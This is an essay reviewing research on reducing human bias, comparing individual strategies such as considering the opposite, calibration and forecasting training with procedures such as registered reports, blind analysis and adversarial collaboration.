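People can try to reduce bias by changing how they think or by following procedures that limit its effect. In randomised experiments, some habits of thought help, but the gains are mostly modest and often limited to the task people practised. Procedures such as registered reports are associated with much larger differences in results, but researchers have rarely tested them by random assignment.

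### Considering the opposite

*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) repeated the capital punishment experiment with new instructions. Some students were told to be as objective and unbiased as possible, and others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. The students who tried to be fair remained biased, while those who considered the opposite rated the two studies much more evenly. In a second experiment, about how people test their impressions of someone's personality, considering the opposite again worked better than trying to be fair.

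This makes sense if people cannot see their own bias. A student who already thinks she is being fair sees nothing to change when asked to be fair, but she can still consider the question about the opposite result. The ratings are more trustworthy than the students' reports of how far their views had moved, which have the same weakness as in 1979.

Thinking of a reason one might be wrong also reduces overconfidence. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had people choose between two answers to a question and then list a reason before saying how sure they were. Their confidence became more realistic when they listed a reason against their answer, but not when they listed one for it, presumably because they had already thought of a supporting reason.

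*How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* (Axt and To, 2024) reviews these and later experiments and calls the strategy widely successful. Some recent results are weaker. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, considering the opposite lowered two of four inflated ratings of a supplier, by about 0.3 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, about 58% of the time a random person who had considered the opposite would give a lower rating than a random person who had not. In *What happened and what proves you wrong?*, 293 people judged an invented police case. Telling them to try to prove themselves wrong did not make them more accurate about an innocent suspect, perhaps because the instruction was too brief.

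Axt and To describe an experiment in which thinking of a second explanation reduced bias only when people found it plausible. Imagining a disliked opponent's point of view is a different exercise, and it can backfire. The Association for Psychological Science's *Putting Yourself in Their Shoes May Make You Less Open* describes experiments by Rhia Catapano and colleagues on subjects such as universal health care. People who argued the other side's case from the perspective of someone with very different values became less open to it, probably because they came up with arguments that would appeal to that person but not to themselves.

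### Saying in advance what would change one's mind

A person can also commit to how she will revise her view before she sees the evidence. An economist might write down that if the next large study finds no job losses, she will lower her credence in such losses from 80% to 63%. If she later finds faults in the study that she had not thought worth mentioning beforehand, the note will at least make her wonder why.

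In *Are Preconceptions Postconceptions?*, Lilley and Wheaton (2024) tested a version of this with 2,000 Americans across nine political issues. On climate change, for example, participants guessed how many of the last 20 years NASA counts among the hottest on record. Some then learned the true figure, 19, and gave their opinions on climate change. Others gave the opinions they would hold if the figure were 19, without learning whether it was. A control group gave their opinions without hearing any figure.

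People who imagined learning the facts said their opinions would shift noticeably, but those who actually learned them gave answers statistically indistinguishable from the control group's. The gap between predicted and actual shifts was widest when the fact was unwelcome to the person's party.

At the end of the survey, the people who had only imagined the facts learned that they were true. When asked the same question again, they mostly kept to their earlier answers. But the commitment made almost no difference to their answers on a second, closely related question about each issue. For instance, one issue's first question was whether the police are systemically racist, and its second was whether to cut police budgets. A week later, much of the gap had come back even on the first question, though it remained smaller there.

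Part of the gap may be an artefact. The people in the hypothetical group answered the same question for three different figures, which strongly encourages varied answers. Those who later stuck to their answers may also have wanted to look consistent. Either way, the narrowness of the effect suggests that a useful commitment has to name the precise belief at stake, and that the person making it should keep it in writing.

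### An hour of forecasting training

The Good Judgment Project, the team that recruited the superforecasters, randomly assigned volunteers to receive either no training or a session of no more than an hour. The training taught people to start from comparison classes, so someone forecasting whether a ceasefire will hold would first ask how often similar ceasefires have held. It also taught them to average independent estimates, revise their forecasts in proportion to the strength of new evidence, and watch for common biases. The table compares the two groups.

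| Tournament year | Trained forecasters | Untrained forecasters | Improvement in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 119 | 152 | 10% |
| 2 | 205 | 194 | 12% |
| 3 | 97 | 116 | 6% |
| 4 | 131 | 102 | 7% |

An improvement of 10% would take a forecaster from a score of 0.20 to 0.18. That is small compared with the differences between individuals, but remarkable for an hour of training, and the trained group kept its lead through each season of about nine months. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers and colleagues (2014) found that training, working in teams, and grouping the best forecasters together each made people better calibrated and better at telling likely events from unlikely ones.

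The comparison includes only people who answered more than 30 questions in the year, so it could be misleading if training affected who stayed. In some years the trained forecasters returned to each question more often, which accounted for part of their advantage. Forecasts were more accurate when people explained them using a comparison class. Lessons about political science, which the project added in the third year, showed no such link to accuracy.

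### Feedback on calibration

Weather forecasters are well calibrated about rain, and they find out every day whether they were right. Calibration courses try to provide similar experience in a few hours. In one exercise, a person who says she is 80% sure of an answer imagines choosing between two ways to win $1,000. She can bet on her answer or spin a wheel that pays out 80% of the time. If she prefers the wheel, she is less than 80% sure.

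Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested 70 Canadian analysts on city populations before and after a commercial calibration course, which lasted three to four hours and included repeated tests with feedback. Before the course, the analysts were badly overconfident when they gave ranges they were 90% sure of, and the course helped a great deal (an improvement of 1.2 standard deviations). But on true-or-false questions they started out underconfident and became more so. People who improved most on one task did not tend to improve on the other.

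The study had no control group. Still, if the analysts had learned to judge how much they knew, they should have become more confident where they had been too cautious. They seem instead to have learned to lower their confidence generally, which helps only people who were overconfident. Testing them on ranges alone would have made the course look very successful.

The results of calibration training also depend on the training and the test. *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration* (Martin and Mandel, 2025) reports no benefit from automated feedback in experiments with 610 and 871 people. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* (Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice, 2023), 153 business students forecast American football games over 11 weeks. Less than half an hour of the more challenging version of the training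 modestly reduced overconfidence.

### Paying for accuracy

If people are biased because they don't care enough about being right, paying them for accuracy should help. According to Axt and To, the evidence that payment reduces bias is weak, and it can even do harm when people don't know how to do better. Benjamin Enke and colleagues offered students in Kenya more than a month's income for correct answers to problems that commonly produce errors of reasoning. The students spent about 40% longer on the problems but hardly did any better.

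Political questions are different, since people may know the right answer but prefer to give another. John Bullock and colleagues found in 2015 that small payments for correct answers cut the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers about political facts by more than half. Some people had evidently been giving answers that favored their party, and payment changed those answers without necessarily changing their beliefs. In experiments by Steve Rathje and colleagues (2023) with 3,364 Americans, a payment of up to a dollar reduced partisan bias in judging headlines by about 30%, mainly because people became more willing to accept true news that favored the other party.

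Even so, some bias remains when money is at stake. Thaler's participants could win $10 by being accurate, but still trusted a message nine points more if it favored their party.

### Attempts to raise intellectual humility

Several teams have tried to make people humbler directly. Paul Hanel and colleagues recorded group discussions among 303 people. Some participants first wrote about a value that mattered to them, on the theory that people who feel secure have less need to win. Linguists who did not know which participants had done this rated the writers' contributions as humbler than the others'. Igor Grossmann and colleagues had people keep a diary about their social experiences for one or four weeks. Those who wrote about themselves in the third person came to reason about conflicts with more humility and attention to other viewpoints than those who wrote in the first person.

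Both experiments measured how people talk or write, not whether they judged evidence better. Asking people to explain, step by step, how a policy they supported would work seemed to do more. Philip Fernbach and colleagues reported in 2013 that people who tried this realised they understood less than they had thought, and that their opinions became more moderate. When Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio repeated the experiment three times, participants also became less sure that they understood the policies, but their opinions did not become more moderate.

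### Whether the gains last and transfer

The most encouraging evidence that debiasing training transfers to other decisions comes from a study of 290 business school students by Anne-Laure Sellier and colleagues. The students had a single training session, a computer game designed to reduce confirmation bias. They also analysed a complicated case about whether to enter a car in a race, some before the training and some days or weeks after it, without knowing that the two were connected. Those who had already trained were 29% less likely to choose the inferior option that confirmation bias favours.

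Other skills do not transfer beyond the subject in which people learned them. Axt and To cite a study in which weather forecasters, though accurate about rain, were more overconfident than university students about general knowledge. *A short educational intervention diminishes causal illusions and specific paranormal beliefs* raises a similar doubt about whether the benefits of a lesson transfer. In the lesson, teenagers fell for a bogus miracle product and then learned how to test such claims. They did better afterwards on a task about whether a drug worked, but that task closely resembled the lesson.

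*Moralization and extremism robustly amplify myside sharing* tested a warning on subjects that, unlike those above, are central to people's lives. Each participant was told which issues they had rated as absolutely important, and that they were most likely to be biased on those issues. People share political news that suits their side more than news that does not, especially on issues they moralise. Warnings and other interventions reduced one-sided sharing slightly at best, and strong moral feeling continued to amplify it. Hubeny, whose experiments assigned people to Team Spain and Team Greece, told the Association for Psychological Science that there are few effective ways to reduce the motivated part of partisan bias.

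### Preregistration and registered reports

Procedures can limit bias without anyone having to notice it. In preregistration, researchers publish a dated plan stating their hypothesis, sample and analysis before they see their data. This aims to limit analytic flexibility and the habit of changing a procedure until it gives the predicted result, which *Under What Conditions Does Theory Obstruct Research Progress?* (Greenwald and colleagues, 1986) describes. The economist who allowed himself three attempts to find job losses would report them 88% of the time. Committing to one analysis before he could tell what it would show would reduce this to 50%, the share of reasonable analyses that show job losses.

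A preregistered plan cannot show what other defensible plans would have found. Finding that out takes many analysts. Preregistration also does little to help if the researcher already knows the data, because he can register the analysis he knows will work.

Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large trials that one American institute had funded to test treatments and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. Of the 25 published afterwards, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, only two did. Other things changed around the same time, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

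Preregistration leaves journals free to reject unwelcome results. For *Publication Prejudices* (1977), Michael Mahoney sent 75 reviewers manuscripts that described the same experiment with different results, and the reviewers were much harsher when the results contradicted their own theoretical views. Registered reports prevent this by having reviewers criticise the question and methods, and the journal accept the paper in principle, before anyone has the results. The journal then publishes whatever the researchers find, provided they follow the plan. *Does familiarity really breed contempt?* records one such acceptance by the reviewing service PCI RR, for a study of whether people like others less as they learn more about them. PCI RR gave the study its highest grade for control of bias because none of the data existed yet.

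Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens (2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. Results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. The 96% is too high to be a fair record of what psychologists test, because even if all their hypotheses were true, studies with a 90% chance of detecting a true effect would support only about 90% of them.

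Bias does not explain the whole 52-point difference, however. More than half of the registered reports were replications, which researchers often undertake because they doubt the original. Replications explain little of the gap, though, since registered reports of new research supported their hypotheses only 50% of the time. Researchers may also choose this format for their riskier ideas.

### Analysing data blind

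Blind analysis hides the result from physicists until the analysis is finished, so they can't stop looking for faults as soon as the result matches the accepted value. One example is the Muon g−2 experiment at Fermilab, near Chicago, which measures the magnetism of muons, heavier relatives of electrons, by timing how fast their spins rotate in a magnetic field. Physicists cared a great deal about the result because an earlier measurement had disagreed with theory.

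1. Two physicists from outside the experiment set the clock that timed the muons to a slightly wrong rate and kept the exact rate secret. Every result would therefore be wrong by an unknown amount, large enough to hide any disagreement with theory.
2. Several teams analysed the data separately. Each added a further secret shift to its own numbers, so that no team could steer towards another's answer.
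3. The teams looked for faults, settled their corrections and error ranges, and removed their own shifts to check that they agreed with one another. The clock's true rate was still secret.
4. The members of the collaboration agreed that the analysis was finished and that they would publish the outcome.
5. In February 2021 they opened the envelopes containing the clock's rate and calculated the answer.

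The result matched the earlier measurement. The physicists could not have adjusted their corrections to get a result they hoped for. Theorists have since revised their prediction, which no longer clearly conflicts with the experiment.

Blinding does not protect against a fault that nobody suspects. In 2011 the OPERA collaboration in Italy analysed its data blind and found that particles called neutrinos seemed to travel faster than light. The main cause was a badly connected optical cable. Blinding had kept the physicists from adjusting their analysis to avoid the strange result, but it could not show that the result was wrong.

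No trials have randomly assigned physicists to analyse data with or without blinding, so the case for blinding rests on its logic and on past measurements that clustered too closely. Biology offers indirect evidence. Drug Discovery and Development's *Scientists Exaggerate Results Without Blind Trials, Study Claims* (2015) reports that experiments in which researchers could see which samples they were testing gave results 27% stronger than blind ones. In the blind experiments, blinding covered data collection as well as analysis, and the researchers who used it may have been more careful in other ways.

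### Opponents who agree on a test

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together and state beforehand what each side expects, often with a neutral colleague to mediate. This is meant to keep people from finding fault with a test only after they see a result they dislike.

If Paul and Ruth agreed beforehand on the likelihood ratio for each possible result, any result would move them in the same direction, but they could still end up disagreeing.

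An early case ended in almost complete agreement. Miriam Erez had found that people worked harder towards goals they had helped to set, while Gary Latham had found that goals set by someone else worked just as well. With Edwin Locke as mediator, they designed experiments together and published them in 1988. Both accepted that their results had differed because Erez's experimenters had assigned goals curtly, while Latham's had explained the reasons for them. When the reasons were explained, assigned goals worked nearly as well as goals people had helped to set.

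A dispute about money and happiness ended in a similar way. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that Americans' day-to-day happiness stopped rising at an income of about $75,000. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth, who had asked 33,391 people how they felt at random moments, found that it kept rising. Kahneman and Killingsworth then worked together, with Barbara Mellers as mediator. They guessed that the levelling off was real but confined to an unhappy minority, and that Kahneman's questions had mostly measured unhappiness. Killingsworth's data supported this. Among the least happy fifth or so, happiness rose with income up to about $100,000 and then levelled off, while among most people it kept rising. Kahneman accepted that his claim about happiness in general had been wrong, and Killingsworth accepted that his averages had hidden a real pattern. Their hypothesis reconciled both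 findings, so neither had to concede everything.

The Cogitate Consortium's comparison of two theories of consciousness, published in *Nature* in April 2025, was a harder test. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that something becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely through a network that includes the front of the brain. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to how strongly a system's parts affect one another, and its supporters expect to find this interaction mainly towards the back of the brain. Proponents of both theories agreed on the predictions, and researchers from neither camp recorded the brain activity of 256 people looking at images.

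| | Global neuronal workspace | Integrated information |
|---|---|---|
| Where activity should reflect what the person sees | The front of the brain as well | The back of the brain |
| When it should occur | In a burst when the image appears and another when it disappears | For as long as the image lasts |
| What the study found | Some of the content appeared at the front, but the second burst was mostly missing | Some lasting activity at the back, but not the lasting synchrony between areas that the theory also predicted |

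Each theory had therefore failed a prediction that its own supporters had approved. Neither side gave up its theory, and each offered reasons why its failure mattered less than its successes. Such reasons can be legitimate, since a prediction depends on assumptions about brains and instruments as well as on the theory. But if those assumptions make the failed predictions weak evidence against the theories, they also make the successful ones weak support. The study's more lasting result may be a public record of what each side had said beforehand would count for or against its theory.

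Scientists can change their minds without formal arrangements. In *Psychologists Substantially (but Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence*, McDiarmid (2021) asked 1,096 psychologists about well-known findings before and after large attempts to repeat them. Their beliefs shifted about as much as they had predicted, unlike those of Lilley and Wheaton's respondents, but less than Bayes' rule required if they trusted the new studies.

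No one has compared adversarial collaborations with similar disputes in which the two sides did not collaborate. People who agree to take part are probably more open to correction than those who refuse.

### Safeguards in name only

Researchers can register a plan and then ignore it. Ben Goldacre and colleagues checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against their registered plans, and only nine had reported their outcomes properly. Between them, the others left out more than 350 planned outcomes and added more than 350 new ones without disclosing the changes. In 2024 *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted a paper that had credited preregistration and similar practices with making findings easier to replicate. The researchers had said that they preregistered their analyses, but their plan did not include the main one.

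Abel Brodeur and colleagues examined preregistration in economics using 15,992 test results from randomised trials. Preregistered studies showed as many signs of results nudged over the threshold of significance as other studies did, but those that had also published a full analysis plan showed fewer. A registration can be little more than a title and a date, so this result suggests that the benefit depends on how much the plan restricts the analysis. Registered reports are harder to fake because reviewers compare the finished paper with the plan. Goldacre's team could detect departures from trial plans only because the plans were public.

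### Safeguards for unwelcome claims only

A person who considers the opposite only when she dislikes a study will become more biased, just as she would if she searched for flaws on only one side. *When do we care about political neutrality?* gives evidence that people apply standards unevenly. In three studies, many partisans said they preferred neutral institutions to ones biased in their favour. Yet they thought bias was more serious, and more in need of correction, when it hurt their side. Those who noticed a bias that helped their side were no more eager to correct it than people who had noticed no bias.

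It is best to apply a safeguard before knowing which way the evidence points. For instance, a reader can judge a paper's methods before looking at its results. Axt and To describe a hiring experiment in which evaluators showed no bias against women after committing to the job criteria before seeing the candidates. Researchers can still be selective about which studies they preregister, but they must decide before seeing the results.

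### Knowledge of bias as a weapon

The essayist Eliezer Yudkowsky complained in *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People* (2007) that people who learn about biases may use the knowledge mainly on their opponents. This is plausible given the bias blind spot, the tendency to see bias more readily in others than in oneself. Accusations of bias can also worsen conflict. Kathleen Kennedy and Emily Pronin found in 2008 that people who saw an opponent as biased were more inclined to fight than to cooperate.

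That does not show that teaching people about bias makes disputes worse, and one set of experiments suggests it can help. Meytal Nasie and colleagues taught Jewish and Palestinian citizens of Israel about naive realism, the conviction that one sees the world as it is and that anyone who disagrees must be ignorant or biased. Participants with more hawkish views then became more open to the other side's account of the conflict. The lesson may have worked because it described a fault that everybody has and did not mention the conflict. A list of biases helps readers label other people's mistakes more than it prompts them to look for their own.

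### Which evidence is stronger

The better experiments have tested safeguards for individuals. Researchers can randomly assign people to consider the opposite or take an hour of training, so they know what caused any difference that appears. But the outcome is usually a rating or quiz answer given within the hour by someone with little at stake. The main exceptions are forecasting studies, which followed people for weeks or months and scored their predictions against real events.

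The evidence for procedures, by contrast, comes from real research with careers at stake, and some of the differences are very large, but the researchers chose for themselves whether to use the procedure. A fall from 96% to 44% is too large to attribute entirely to which researchers chose registered reports. The case for procedures also depends less on psychology, because someone who does not know the clock's rate cannot adjust her answer toward a preferred result, whether or not she has one.

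Procedures also have the advantage that other people can check them. When an economist says she considered the opposite, readers cannot tell how long she spent doing so. If she published a detailed plan before she had the data, they can compare it with her paper and trust her conclusion more if the two match. However, most disputed questions involve no new data, and someone weighing ten old studies may have only habits of thought to guard against bias.
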